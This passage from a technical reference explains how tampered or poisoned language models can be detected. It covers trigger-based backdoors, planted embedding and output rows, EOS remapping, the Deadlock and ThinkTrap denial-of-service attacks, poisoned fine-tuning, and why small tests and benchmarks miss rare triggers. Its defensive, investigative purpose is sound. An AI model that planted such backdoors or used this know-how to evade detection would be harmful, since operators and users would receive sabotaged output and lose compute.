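When *r* is zero, the error bar has no width, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain that the formula relies on a large-sample approximation, and recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval for small tests. In simulations with 15 yes-or-no results, reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a nominal 95% Wilson interval contained the true rate 96% of the time, compared with 72% for a standard t-interval.

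When the token appears in none of *N* outputs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for its rate is 3.84 ÷ (*N* + 3.84). With 256 outputs this is about 1.5%, the figure Liu and colleagues report for donors that never emitted the token. A service that produces a million answers a day could therefore emit the token in up to about 15,000 of them and still be consistent with a test that found none.

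Small samples make other rates uncertain too. The untampered Llama model's compliance rates were 21.05% and 26.32%, which match 4 and 5 out of 19. If there were only 19 prompts, the two rates differ by a single answer, and the Wilson interval for the lower one runs from about 9% to 43%. The rise to 84% after tampering is still far too large to be sampling error.

A tester can also choose the sample size based on the rarest behaviour that matters, using the formula for SER with outputs in place of steps. If a behaviour occurs in one output in a thousand, 256 independent outputs have a 23% chance of including it. To see it at least once with 95% probability, the tester needs about 3,000 outputs, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. A sample of that size would contain three occurrences on average.

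These calculations assume independent outputs. Ten answers to each of 300 prompts make 3,000 outputs, but if the behaviour depends on the topic, they contain much less information than answers to 3,000 different prompts. Under greedy decoding, repeating a prompt should produce the same answer each time and add no information. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual error bars were unreliable for small tests with related questions, even after a standard correction for grouped questions.

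If the tampering depends on a trigger, a test can detect it only when the prompts contain that trigger. If a trigger always works but occurs in one user prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 prompts has only a 26% chance of including it. If no ordinary user would type the trigger, no number of ordinary prompts will reveal the behaviour, and finding no cases in such a test is evidence only about the model's normal output.

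Researchers can study rare behaviour without generating millions of answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour and extrapolate from the highest probabilities. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

Eshra and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. They might generate a batch of answers, keep the prompts that led to the longest tenth, make variations on those prompts, and repeat. If two rounds each keep a tenth, and a tenth of the final batch exceeds the length of interest, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. This took as few as 200 answers in their tests. The estimate applies to the artificial prompts the method generates, so it does not give the rate among real users.

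The staged method works for behaviour that varies by degree, such as length or repetition. It would probably not find an unknown trigger, because a prompt one character away from the trigger may get a normal answer.

### What ordinary benchmarks miss

Many benchmarks, such as the widely used multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, do not require the model to write freely. Evaluators often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the four answer letters. As in the toy example, raising the score of one unrelated token does not change which of the four letters is most probable. The model can therefore be marked correct even if it would have written the manipulated token instead of a letter.

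Perplexity is more sensitive, but it is an average. It measures how well a model predicts an existing text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log(probability given to each actual token))

Lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose a manipulated token that never occurs in the test text takes 1% of the probability at every step. Each token in the test text then keeps 99% of its former probability, so perplexity rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.99, for example from 20 to 20.2. Few people would investigate such a small change, although the manipulated token would appear at least once in 92% of 256-token outputs.

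Liu and colleagues found both detectable and nearly undetectable cases. When they transplanted tokens from Ministral-3B into Qwen2-0.5B, a breaker token appeared in at least 98% of outputs. Compared with a clean transplant, it raised perplexity from 43 to 735 and lowered accuracy from 41% to 2% on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage from its whole vocabulary. MMLU accuracy stayed at 34%. In a transplant from Qwen3-0.6B into Gemma-2-2B, a breaker token appeared in up to 88% of outputs, but perplexity rose only from 28.4 to 28.8, LAMBADA accuracy fell by one point, and MMLU accuracy again did not change.

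Perplexity tests can miss a tag that the model adds only after completing a reply to a user, because a test text such as an encyclopedia article may never include the context that raises the tag's probability. A rare trigger is just as easy to miss. If one question in a 1,000-question benchmark contained it, a wrong answer there would lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, well within the standard error of about 1.4 points for a model that gets 70% right.

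Some evaluators instead have one model measure the perplexity of text that another model has generated. This can give good scores to the looping they are trying to detect, because a loop becomes easy to predict after a few repetitions. Piet and colleagues considered perplexity as a measure of quality and rejected it because it favours repetitive text.

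## Stopping too early: when the end signal is misplaced

A misplaced stop signal cuts the output short, and everything before the break may be correct. Unlike most manipulated tokens, it leaves nothing in the output to count. "EOS remapping" can refer to at least four ways of causing this, each with the fault in a different place.

### What EOS remapping can mean

The software may stop at the wrong token ID. In the answer "2 + 2 = 4.", token 314 is the equals sign. If somebody added 314 to the stop list, the model would choose the same tokens as before, but the software would end the answer at the equals sign. It would also cut short any other answer containing that token, but not answers without it. The weights and vocabulary are intact, so correcting one setting fixes the problem.

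The vocabulary may instead assign the stop role to another token. The tokenizer's settings name one token as EOS, and some software takes its stop ID from there. If somebody changes that entry, the model still ends its answers with the original token, because its weights have not changed. The software then cuts an answer off wherever the newly named token occurs. If that token never occurs, the answer runs past its natural end because the software ignores the original token. Reassigning the role is not suspicious in itself, since Qwen openly registers its end-of-turn token as EOS.

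A planted vector can make the real stop token too likely. In the toy vocabulary at the start of this reference, altering one output row raised the EOS probability from 3.2% to 64.4%. In this case, all the settings are correct and the software stops as it should, but the model emits EOS before its output is complete.

Training can also make a model stop early when a trigger appears in the prompt. The model answers normally without the trigger but returns a fragment or nothing when it is present. The cause may be spread over many weights, so the settings and each individual row of a weight matrix may look normal.

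| Meaning | Where the fault lies | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The software watches for the wrong ID | Stop list | Answers break off at the same token every time |
| The vocabulary gives the stop role to another token | Tokenizer settings | Some answers break off at that token and others run on |
| A planted vector makes EOS too likely | Output row of the EOS token | Answers on many topics break off at irregular points |
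| Training ties stopping to a trigger | Weights in general | Answers are normal except when the trigger is present |

### Stopping as a probability

Let *h* be the probability that the next token is the stop token, given that the answer has not ended yet. If *h* is the same at every step, the average length follows from a short argument. The model always generates one token. With probability 1 − *h* that token is not the stop token, and the expected number of tokens still to come is the same as it was at the start. The mean length *L*, counting the stop token, must therefore satisfy:

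*L* = 1 + (1 − *h*) × *L*, which gives *L* = 1 ÷ *h*

An *h* of 0.005 gives a mean length of 200 tokens, and an *h* of 0.05 gives 20. Individual lengths vary widely. With a mean of 200, half of all answers end within 139 tokens. The probability that an answer is still going after *n* tokens is (1 − *h*)^*n*.

| *h* | Mean length | Still going after 20 tokens | After 200 | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
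| 0.05 | 20 | 36% | Under 0.01% | Almost none |
| 0.005 | 200 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.00005 | 20,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The last row shows the opposite failure, where *h* is so close to zero that nearly every answer runs to the length cap. With a cap of 2,000 tokens, the software would cut off 90% of them.

In real models, *h* varies, and is normally close to zero in the middle of a sentence and high once the answer is complete. A planted vector would more realistically add a small chance of stopping at every step before the natural end. The table covers this case too, if *h* stands for the added chance. At *h* = 0.005, about 90% of answers that need 20 tokens would reach their natural end, but only 37% of those that need 200, and almost none of those that need 2,000. A model with this fault could do well on a test of one-line answers but hardly ever finish a long program.

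Sampling settings can hide the fault, because top-p sampling and greedy decoding would both usually rule out an EOS token with a probability of only 0.5%. A test therefore needs to use the same settings as users will. If the row is altered more strongly, EOS can become the most likely token even where the text should continue. Greedy decoding will then stop early too, and the same prompt should break off at the same place every time.

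### What an early stop can do

Stopping too early is often less dangerous when the failure is obvious. Code that breaks off inside a function usually fails to run, so the programmer finds out quickly. If it breaks off between two functions, the program may run without the part that checks its input. A tool call without its closing bracket is normally invalid, so the tool rejects it. An agent may then retry, and the user pays for each failed attempt.

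Missing warnings are harder to notice, because writers tend to put exceptions after the main point. Suppose the full answer is "You can take these two medicines together. People with kidney disease should not." If the model stops after the first sentence, the answer is grammatical and looks finished, but it is dangerous for people with kidney disease. Similarly, if a model is asked to list the faults in a contract and stops before the first one, the contract appears to have none.

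Reasoning models can also stop thinking too early. *When LLMs Copy to Think* (2025), which studies input-based attacks on reasoning models, distinguishes ending the output prematurely from ending the reasoning prematurely. When the reasoning ends prematurely, the model emits the token that closes it and moves straight to a conclusion, which makes the answer less accurate on complex problems. The final answer can still look complete and end with a normal stop token. A tester who calculated the early-stop rate only from final answers would miss this, so they would also have to compare the length of the reasoning with a clean model's.

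### How good the evidence is

No one appears to have published an experiment in which tampering with a model's files or weights made it end its answers early. The case for taking the threat seriously rests on the mechanism and on related results.

The closest proposal is in the first two versions of Liu and colleagues' paper on breaker tokens, which suggest mapping a planted token to EOS. No version seems to test this, and the experiments measure only how often a visible token appears.

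Liu and colleagues argue in an appendix that each effect doesn't need its own test, because an attacker who can make the model emit a particular ID can trivially choose the string attached to it.

Half of this argument also applies to early stopping. The text generated before the planted token first appears does not depend on what the token does. If the software had treated the token as a stop signal, the share of answers ending at it would therefore have equalled the measured SER, the share of answers containing the token. When Liu and colleagues transplanted tokens from Ministral-3B into Qwen2-0.5B, the breaker token appeared in every answer to their mathematics prompts. If it had been a stop signal, none of those answers would have reached its natural end.

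Whether a token ends an answer depends on the stop list, not on the token's text. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the donor's vocabulary and add a row, but who cannot touch the base model, the transplant program or the user's software. Programs outside that attacker's control therefore determine whether a stop role assigned in the donor would survive the transplant and reach the final stop list. This needs a separate test, because an experiment on visible tokens cannot answer it.

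The published figures also do not show how much of each answer would remain if the breaker token were a stop signal. In a transplant from Qwen2-0.5B into Ministral-3B, the token made up 9.4% of the generated tokens but appeared in only 66% of outputs. If it had been equally likely at every step, more than 99% of 50-token outputs would have contained it, so its appearances must have been concentrated in some outputs. A stop signal would end the answer at its first appearance, and neither figure gives that position.

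Other experiments also make early stopping plausible. Yan and colleagues showed that changing the EOS output row can keep a model from stopping, and the arithmetic also allows the opposite change. Early stopping should be easier to cause than endless output, because the model has to generate EOS only once before the answer is complete. Endless output requires suppressing EOS at every step, including those where the answer is complete and EOS would normally have a high score.

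The closest result to triggered termination is the backdoor tested by Li and colleagues that produced a fixed refusal message. It shows that training can attach a short, complete reply to a trigger, and an empty reply is a small extension of this. The behaviours still differ, because a user who sees a refusal knows that something is missing. One possible reason for the lack of direct experiments is that researchers on denial of service have concentrated on long outputs, which use up the operator's computing time, rather than short ones, which save it.

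In an earlier paper, *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used a search program to find prompts that forced unaltered chat models to produce chosen outputs. They ran each prompt 50 times and measured how much of the target text appeared. A 256-token prompt made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce a preselected series of numbers every time, although the model had practically no chance of writing it otherwise. Prompts of only 8 or 16 tokens forced a short obscene phrase 100% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and two other models, 43% on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat and 33% on Amber-Safe.

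The study also covers attacks on a model's control flow, which include forcing it to stop early. The model generates EOS in the same way as any other token, so the same kind of search can in principle target it. Geiping and colleagues cite a proof by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that, under some assumptions, a long enough prompt can produce any behaviour that has a non-zero probability. This includes ending at once, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. The proof does not show that the necessary prompt would be short enough to use.

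Similarly, *When LLMs Copy to Think* lists a premature EOS among the possible effects of manipulated input, but its illustrated example is endless repetition. These prompt attacks are not tampering, but they matter to an investigator because a hostile document in the prompt can produce the same empty answer as an altered model.

### Innocent explanations and how to test them

A length limit is the simplest explanation for an answer that breaks off. It may also explain why a reasoning model returns nothing, because the model can reach the limit while producing reasoning that the user never sees. In both cases, the software records the length limit as the reason for ending, and raising the limit solves the problem.

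Accidental stop-token errors can make a model stop too late or too early. The official stop list for Llama 3 8B Instruct lacked an ID, so the model ran on. A list with an extra ID cuts answers short, as when software for gpt-oss treats the end of the reasoning message as the end of the answer. Someone who fixes a run-on model by adding several likely-looking IDs can easily make it stop too early. An investigator can detect this by comparing the last token ID in the output with that of the token the model normally uses to finish an answer.

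Refusals are short too, but they usually form complete sentences and end with the normal stop token. A system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator puts before a conversation, can make refusals much more common. Geiping and colleagues deliberately used an old standard system prompt for Llama 2 that Meta had withdrawn because it led the model to refuse too many harmless requests. *When LLMs Copy to Think* describes how manipulated input could also make a model produce phrases that trigger a safety filter, which then ends the response. The input is the cause, but the record may show only that a filter intervened.

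Training mistakes are the hardest to distinguish from tampering. Suppose a developer shortens long training examples to save memory, and the training program adds EOS after each cut. The model learns that an answer may end mid-sentence, so it emits a real EOS too early, as it would with a planted vector.

An investigator who has the official release can narrow down the cause by swapping its files for the suspect ones. If the suspect weights work properly with the official tokenizer, template and settings, the fault is in the suspect copy of one of those files. If the official weights also stop early with the official files and the same prompt, the likely cause is the prompt or the serving software. If only the suspect weights stop early, the weights have been altered.

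| Cause | Recorded reason for ending | Where answers break off | Test that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length cap | Length limit | At the same token count, whatever the content | Raise the cap |
| Wrong stop ID | A stop at an unexpected token | Wherever that token occurs | Use the official stop list and tokenizer |
| Refusal | Normal stop token | After a complete refusal | Read the answer and repeat without the system prompt |
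| Adversarial prompt | Normal stop token | Only with that prompt | Give the same prompt to the official model |
| Altered EOS row | Normal stop token | At irregular points, on many topics | Compare EOS probabilities with the official model's |
| Trained trigger | Normal stop token | Only when the trigger is present | Remove parts of the prompt one at a time |

Comparing EOS probabilities is more sensitive than waiting for broken answers. The investigator feeds a complete answer from the official model to both models and reads the probability that each assigns to EOS at every step. A 200-token answer provides 200 readings. If the suspect model has an extra 0.001 chance of stopping at each step, those readings should show it directly, whereas ten sampled answers of 20 tokens each would have only an 18% chance of including an early stop.

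The same readings help distinguish a planted vector from a trigger. An altered end-of-sequence (EOS) row tends to raise the EOS probability on many unrelated prompts, while a trigger raises it only when a particular part of the prompt is present. The readings cannot show whether the training that caused an early stop was careless or malicious. Comparing the weights with the official release can help, because ordinary fine-tuning usually changes many values. If only the EOS row differs, the change is much harder to explain as a training mistake.

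## Failing to stop: repetition and endless reasoning

A model may also keep writing after it has finished the answer, or never reach an answer. People use the term "infinite loop" for at least four different outcomes. The table shows what each might look like in response to the question "What is 2 + 2?"

| Outcome | Possible output | Clearest sign |
|---|---|---|
| One token repeated | "4 4 4 4 4 4 4 …" | Token share close to 100% |
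| A phrase repeated | "The answer is 4. The answer is 4. The answer is …" | High repeated n-gram rate |
| Varied text that never ends | "It is 4, which is also the number of seasons. The seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, which …" | Length alone |
| Reasoning that never reaches an answer | "That makes 4. But wait, perhaps this is a trick question. Let me check again …" | No end-of-thinking token |

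The categories overlap, since a reasoning model stuck on "wait, but wait" is both repeating a phrase and failing to reach an answer. Output can also continue because the software ignores a stop token that the model correctly produced, as happened with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Checking the output's token IDs for the stop token distinguishes this case from a model that fails to stop.

None of these outputs is infinite, because the software stops generating at the length cap. Without a cap, the model would eventually fill its context window (the largest number of tokens it can process at once), or the computer would run out of memory. Sampling also usually ends the output, because it eventually picks the EOS token. In the stopping-probability model from the previous section, an EOS probability of 1 in 100,000 at every step gives an average length of 100,000 tokens. Greedy decoding and top-p sampling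 can reduce that probability to zero, and then only the length cap, the context window or the computer's memory limits the output.

When researchers report an infinite loop, they therefore mean that the output reached the token limit they had set. The limits in the experiments below range from 128 to 32,768 tokens, and an output that reaches 128 tokens is weak evidence that the model would continue to 32,768.

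### How untampered models get into loops

Untampered models can fall into loops because their own output becomes part of the text from which they predict the next token. In training text, a phrase that has occurred three times in a row is probably part of a chorus or a table, so a fourth copy is a good guess. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave most of the phrases they tested a higher probability with each repetition.

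Suppose a toy model has written a phrase once and has a 50% chance of repeating it. The chance of another copy rises to 75% after two copies and 87.5% after three. The chance of stopping continues to halve with each copy. Multiplying the chances of repetition gives a 29% probability that the model repeats the phrase forever. Once it has written five copies, that probability is 94%. If the chance of another copy were instead fixed at 87.5%, the model would always stop eventually, after eight copies on average.

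Greedy decoding makes loops more likely. With it, the toy model would never leave the loop after its second copy, because another copy is then always the most probable continuation. Methods that search for the most probable text were especially prone to repetition, and Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling as an alternative in the same paper.

Reasoning models can also get stuck in loops by repeatedly checking their work. Their training encourages this checking, so they often follow a step with a word like "wait" and then reconsider it. This is useful when the step contains a mistake. If the check finds nothing new, the text after it looks much like the text before it, and another "wait" becomes likely. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its R1 models to prevent endless repetition or incoherent output, and Qwen warns against greedy decoding in Qwen3's thinking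 mode for a similar reason.

The most useful numerical baseline here comes from the clean models that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared with their tampered ones in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*. They tested four small reasoning models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, at a cap of 4,000 tokens, and two of them again at 20,000, partly on larger samples.

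| Mathematics test | Clean answers that reached 4,000 tokens | Clean answers that reached 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 0–4% | 0–0.6% |
| MATH500 | 2–7% | 2–2.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics part | 0–14% | 1.8–4.6% |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | Not tested | 13–17% |

These rates do not show whether a model was looping or still working. On the AIME problems, the clean models used about 12,000 tokens on average with a cap of 20,000, so at least half of their answers must have been longer than 4,000 tokens. It may therefore be normal for a suspect reasoning model to run to 20,000 tokens on one competition problem in six, but it is not normal for it to do so on school arithmetic.

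### A planted token that fills the answer

The simplest planted loop can start without a repeated phrase. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model responded to an ordinary instruction with a breaker token that filled all 256 tokens of the answer. The clean output for the same prompt was fluent and relevant.

The planted row causes this by giving its token a high score in almost any context. Liu and colleagues design the row so that, after the transplant, it points in the direction of the base model's average hidden state, which makes its dot product with most hidden states high. The EOS row is unchanged, but the planted token scores higher than EOS even where a sentence is complete. Once the token has appeared several times, ordinary self-reinforcement may strengthen the loop.

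One answer that fills the 256-token cap is weak evidence of how long the loop would last. Even a model with a constant 1.2% chance of stopping at each step would fill 256 tokens in about one answer in twenty. In another pair, with a SmolLM2 base and a Qwen2 donor, the breaker token made up 100% of the generated tokens across a whole set of test prompts. This is much stronger evidence that the token takes over the output, but the cap was again only 256 tokens.

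### Poisoned fine-tuning in 2024

Gao and colleagues first asked seven unaltered models for very long outputs, such as a count from 0 to 16,000 or thousands of repetitions of a word. The models either refused or stopped early, and their answers averaged less than 2,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues attribute this limit to fine-tuning, because a model trained only on short answers learns to end its own answers fairly soon.

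They then tested whether a poisoned example could remove the limit. Using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, they trained GPT-4o on nine ordinary examples and one extremely long repetition, for less than a dollar. When asked to repeat something, the model gave answers averaging 16,384 tokens, the maximum allowed, compared with 489 for a version trained on ten ordinary examples. For GPT-4o mini, the average rose from 584 to 16,384. Neither model's answers to ordinary questions changed noticeably in length or quality.

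The tampered models repeated the right word but ignored how many times the user wanted it repeated. This happened only when someone asked for repetition, and poisoned examples based on long articles or source code did not have the same effect. These models are old, and the experiment cannot show whether today's fine-tuning services would accept such a poisoned example.

An attacker who publishes an open-weight model controls the whole training procedure and can use a trigger unrelated to repetition. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned four open models to respond to such a trigger, poisoning 1% of the training examples. The table gives the average number of tokens in answers to prompts containing the trigger.

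| Model | Clean training | EOS left out | Repetitive answers, EOS left out | EOS penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 135 | 135 | 4,485 | 16,384 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 117 | 107 | 4,276 | 13,658 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 153 | 152 | 8,349 | 15,566 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 125 | 2,843 | 9,636 | 16,384 |

Leaving EOS out of otherwise normal answers made almost no difference except on Mistral. The omission probably had little effect because the models were trained on many other answers that do end, and nothing in the poisoned examples contradicts them. Penalising EOS is more direct because it lowers the probability of EOS at every position in the poisoned answers. Without the trigger, the models trained this way gave answers 3% to 33% longer than normal on the same test questions, which few users would notice.

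Gao and colleagues also poisoned agents, whose tasks can fail to end even when the model's own output ends normally. When the trigger was present, a coding agent wrote a program containing an endless loop every time. Agents that operated a computer's command line got stuck in 90% to 100% of cases, and shopping agents in 97% to 100%. A token cap does not stop a program that runs forever, so the operator also needs a time limit on every tool.

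### Gibberish from poisoned pretraining

Researchers also use "denial of service" for useless answers that need not be long. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the poisoned documents were imitation conversations in which the user's message contained a trigger and the assistant replied with random characters. The researchers trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained the models further in the usual way to make them helpful and safe.

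The planted behaviour survived, and with the trigger present, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. They did so even though the imitation conversations used other models' chat templates, since an attacker would not know which one the developer would choose. The researchers report that the attack persisted with only 0.001% of the data poisoned, or about a million tokens out of 100 billion.

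In the experiment, an answer counted as gibberish if its perplexity, measured by another model, was above 100. This test works for random characters but would miss most loops. The experiment is strong evidence that pretraining can plant a lasting trigger, but it is not evidence that the model fails to stop, because random text can end after 50 tokens.

### The Deadlock attack of 2025

Zhang and colleagues' Deadlock attack overwrites only the embedding row of a single token in a reasoning model, leaving the tokenizer, stop list and layers unchanged. When that token appears at the start of a prompt, the model looks up the planted vector, and its layers combine the vector with the rest of the text at every later step.

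The planted vector strengthens a tendency the model already has. At the end of a sentence in its reasoning, a model can move on or begin the next sentence with a word like "wait" or "but". Zhang and colleagues searched for a vector that makes these words as likely as possible after punctuation. The vector does not target EOS or the end-of-thinking token, but if the model follows every sentence with another sentence of doubt, it never reaches a point where either token would be likely.

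The attack requires a change to the model because users can type only existing tokens, and none of these has a suitable vector. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing their vector with the closest one in the model's vocabulary, and the effect disappeared every time. Neither training the vector to tolerate random noise nor repeatedly moving it to the nearest real token during the search solved this. So the attacker has to alter the model before the victim downloads it, then send the trigger to the victim's service like any other user.

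All four tampered models reached the 4,000-token cap on every prompt that contained the trigger. The clean models averaged between 525 and 1,631 tokens on the same tests. Each test had only 43 to 50 problems, so a 100% rate of reaching the cap on one test is still consistent with a true rate of about 92%.

The 20,000-token results are more informative, because they include problems on which clean models also write at length:

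| Model | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, triggered | AIME, clean | AIME, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.6% | 94% | 13% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0% | 100% | 17% | 100% |

The gap is far too large for natural overthinking to explain. The loop is not always permanent, however. All of the Phi model's GSM8K answers reached 4,000 tokens, but 6% ended before 20,000, after about 9,300 tokens on average.

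The "endless reasoning" in the published examples is repetition rather than extended work on the problem. In one test question, a man arm-wrestles 20 people and beats 80% of them, and the model has to work out how many he lost to. The clean models solved it in 288 to 793 tokens. With the trigger, the published outputs consist almost entirely of variations on "wait, but wait", sometimes preceded by fragments of words. A simple check for repetition would probably catch these particular outputs.

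Zhang and colleagues also tried three methods that normally shorten reasoning, including asking the model to be concise and skipping the thinking stage. None kept the tampered models from reaching the 4,000-token cap. A limit on the thinking stage alone would probably fail too, because the model can continue the loop in its final answer.

Without the trigger, a model with separate embedding and output tables should perform exactly as before. On the small tests, accuracy without the trigger fell by as much as ten percentage points, but on larger tests of two of the models, it changed by between −2.6 and +2.4 points. The larger falls on the small tests were therefore probably due to chance, and an operator could not have used them to identify the tampered model.

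### Prompts that make an unaltered model run on

A prompt alone can also cause long output. In their 2024 work on coercing models, Geiping and colleagues found a string of unrelated words that made an unaltered Llama-2-7B-Chat generate without stopping. Their search program used the model's weights to improve the prompt step by step, so it could not work directly on a model whose weights are private.

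In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement. Their program sends a prompt to a service, counts the tokens in the answer, and uses the count to choose the next prompts. They tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with answers capped at 4,096 tokens. The search found prompts that led to answers of about that length. Finding one such prompt cost from about two cents for DeepSeek R1 to 44 cents for a more expensive OpenAI model, at mid-2025 prices.

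An output of 4,096 tokens is modest for a reasoning model, although the attack's name suggests infinite thinking. The clean models in the Deadlock experiments wrote three times as much on competition problems. Unrelated models mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on the same ThinkTrap prompts, which is better evidence than the output length that the prompts cause abnormal behaviour. If the prompts were simply difficult, those models should have written long answers too.

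Prompts made for one model worked fairly well on others trained on the same DeepSeek R1 answers, even when the underlying models came from different families. They worked poorly on other Llama models that weren't trained on those answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the weakness probably comes from fine-tuning, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning examples determine how long a model's answers are.

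The attack on DeepSeek R1 worked at every temperature setting from 0 to 1.7. Li and colleagues explain that a low temperature encourages repetition, while a high one makes the EOS token less likely at the end of a sentence. Raising the temperature can therefore turn a repeated phrase into varied text that still does not end.

As with other adversarial prompts, replacing the model with an official copy does not help. An investigator who tests the prompt on the official model to rule out tampering needs exactly the same version, because these prompts do not work reliably on other versions.

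### What a runaway answer costs

A single runaway answer is cheap. At the prices Li and colleagues list, 20,000 output tokens cost about four cents from DeepSeek R1 and 20 cents from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The increase over a normal answer matters more. In the Deadlock experiments, a GSM8K answer from the R1-based Llama model grew from 709 tokens to 20,000, and the time to produce it rose from 18 seconds to almost nine minutes.

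Loops of that length would raise the operator's total output by less than 3% if one request in a thousand caused them, but would more than double it if one in twenty did. An accidental loop or a rare trigger is therefore mainly a problem for the person waiting for the answer, while an attacker who sends the trigger repeatedly can slow the service for everyone.

When answers take longer, more of them are in progress at once, because the average number in progress equals the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. At ten requests a minute, that average is below two if each takes ten seconds, but 40 if each takes four minutes. Each answer in progress occupies memory, because the server stores intermediate results for all of its tokens.

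Li and colleagues saw both effects on a private server with four older consumer graphics cards. The server ran an 8-billion-parameter model with a cap of 32,768 tokens. They sent it ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute, which an ordinary request limit would allow. Each prompt initially added about four minutes of computation. After about 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. The researchers did not try this on commercial services, which have far more hardware, so the experiment does not show that a few requests a minute could bring down a large provider.

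An operator who charges a flat fee bears the cost of the extra tokens, but a customer who pays by the token bears it if the service bills for everything generated. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Token Inflation* that OpenAI charges users for the full reasoning of its o1 and o3 models but shows them only a short summary. A customer may therefore see a large bill and a short answer without being able to check whether the model was stuck in a loop. Hoque and colleagues also show that a dishonest provider could report reasoning tokens that the model never generated, so a large bill doesn't prove that a loop occurred.

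### Caps, budgets and loop detectors

Of these limits, only a length cap works on every kind of runaway output, because it does not depend on what the text contains. However, the right cap is hard to choose. On Li and colleagues' small server, a cap of 128 tokens kept the service stable during the attack, a cap of 256 did not, and a cap of 1,024 was almost as bad as none.

Those figures depend heavily on the hardware. If every answer reaches the cap, ten requests a minute require about 21 tokens per second with a cap of 128 and 43 with a cap of 256. The server evidently could not produce much more than that. A server that produced 2,000 tokens per second could keep up with the same attack even if every answer ran to 12,000 tokens, provided it had enough memory.

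A cap also cuts off legitimate work. A limit of 4,000 tokens would have interrupted up to 14% of the clean models' answers on the MMLU-Pro mathematics problems and at least half of those on AIME. Even a 20,000-token limit would have interrupted about one AIME answer in seven. When this happens, the user pays for a long computation and may get no answer, which is what the attacker wanted. Setting separate caps for different tasks reduces these interruptions. A customer-service chatbot rarely needs 4,000 tokens, but a model that writes proofs may need ten times as many.

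Operators can also limit how many tokens each user consumes. This is a better defence against this attack than a limit of, say, ten requests a minute, which counts an answer of 20 tokens the same as one of 32,768. A token budget slows a single attacker without restricting the length of any one answer. However, an attacker with many accounts can get around it, and an honest customer with a lot of difficult work will reach the limit sooner than most.

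Loop detectors are meant to end only the bad answers. Li and colleagues tested one that looked for repeated runs of four tokens, on a larger server running a 70-billion-parameter model. The service still collapsed after a few dozen ThinkTrap prompts, because the outputs repeated ideas in different words. The detector also reduced the server's throughput before the attack had any effect. Such a detector should work much better on a breaker token that fills the whole output, or on "wait, but wait", though Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a loop with more varied wording.

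A detector with a strict repetition threshold would also cut off tables, code and other legitimately repetitive text. Waiting for several hundred tokens of near-identical text will interrupt fewer legitimate answers and still stop a simple loop long before a 20,000-token cap, but the detector will continue to miss endless output whose wording varies.

The most successful defence in the ThinkTrap tests was to pause each request after a quota of, for example, 1,024 tokens, save its progress and move it to the back of the queue. This stopped a runaway answer from holding up all the others, and the service survived an attack by a single user. But legitimate long answers took considerably longer because the server kept interrupting them, and Li and colleagues expect that several attackers at once could still fill the queue.

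## Hidden marks of ownership

An ownership mark is a planted signal meant to show whose model or vocabulary is in use. Early stops and runaway answers spoil a model's output, but a good ownership mark changes it so little that most users never notice. Developers want these marks because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can ignore its licence and sell access to it under another name. The developer can see only the text that such a service returns, so the mark has to appear in that text. The same techniques also let people mark models they don't own.

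### Watermarks, fingerprints and tags

A text watermark is a statistical pattern spread over many generated tokens, and testing for it requires a secret key. A model fingerprint is a secret input-output behaviour. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) defines one as a trigger prompt paired with a target completion. The owner checks for the fingerprint by sending the prompt to a suspect model and seeing whether the answer begins with the target. A visible tag is a string in the output that names or hints at an owner.

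| Mark | Planted signal | Who can check it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | A preference for certain tokens, which a key selects | Anyone with the key and enough text | The text probably came from a model with this preference |
| Model fingerprint | A secret answer to a secret prompt | Anyone who knows the pair and can query the model | The suspect model probably shares an origin with the marked one |
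| Visible tag | A string in the output | Any reader | A model, or a person copying it, wrote the string |

An owner can also use a watermark as a fingerprint, by putting questions to a suspect service and testing its answers for the pattern.

Some identifying marks do not have to be planted. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes TRAP, which searches for a prompt that makes one model give a chosen answer while other models answer at random. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) describes a signature in the way a model ranks its tokens, which every modern language model has. This signature is very hard to forge, but any change to the weights replaces it completely. It can therefore identify an exact copy of a model but not a fine-tuned one, so an owner who expects a thief to modify the model needs a mark that survives such changes.

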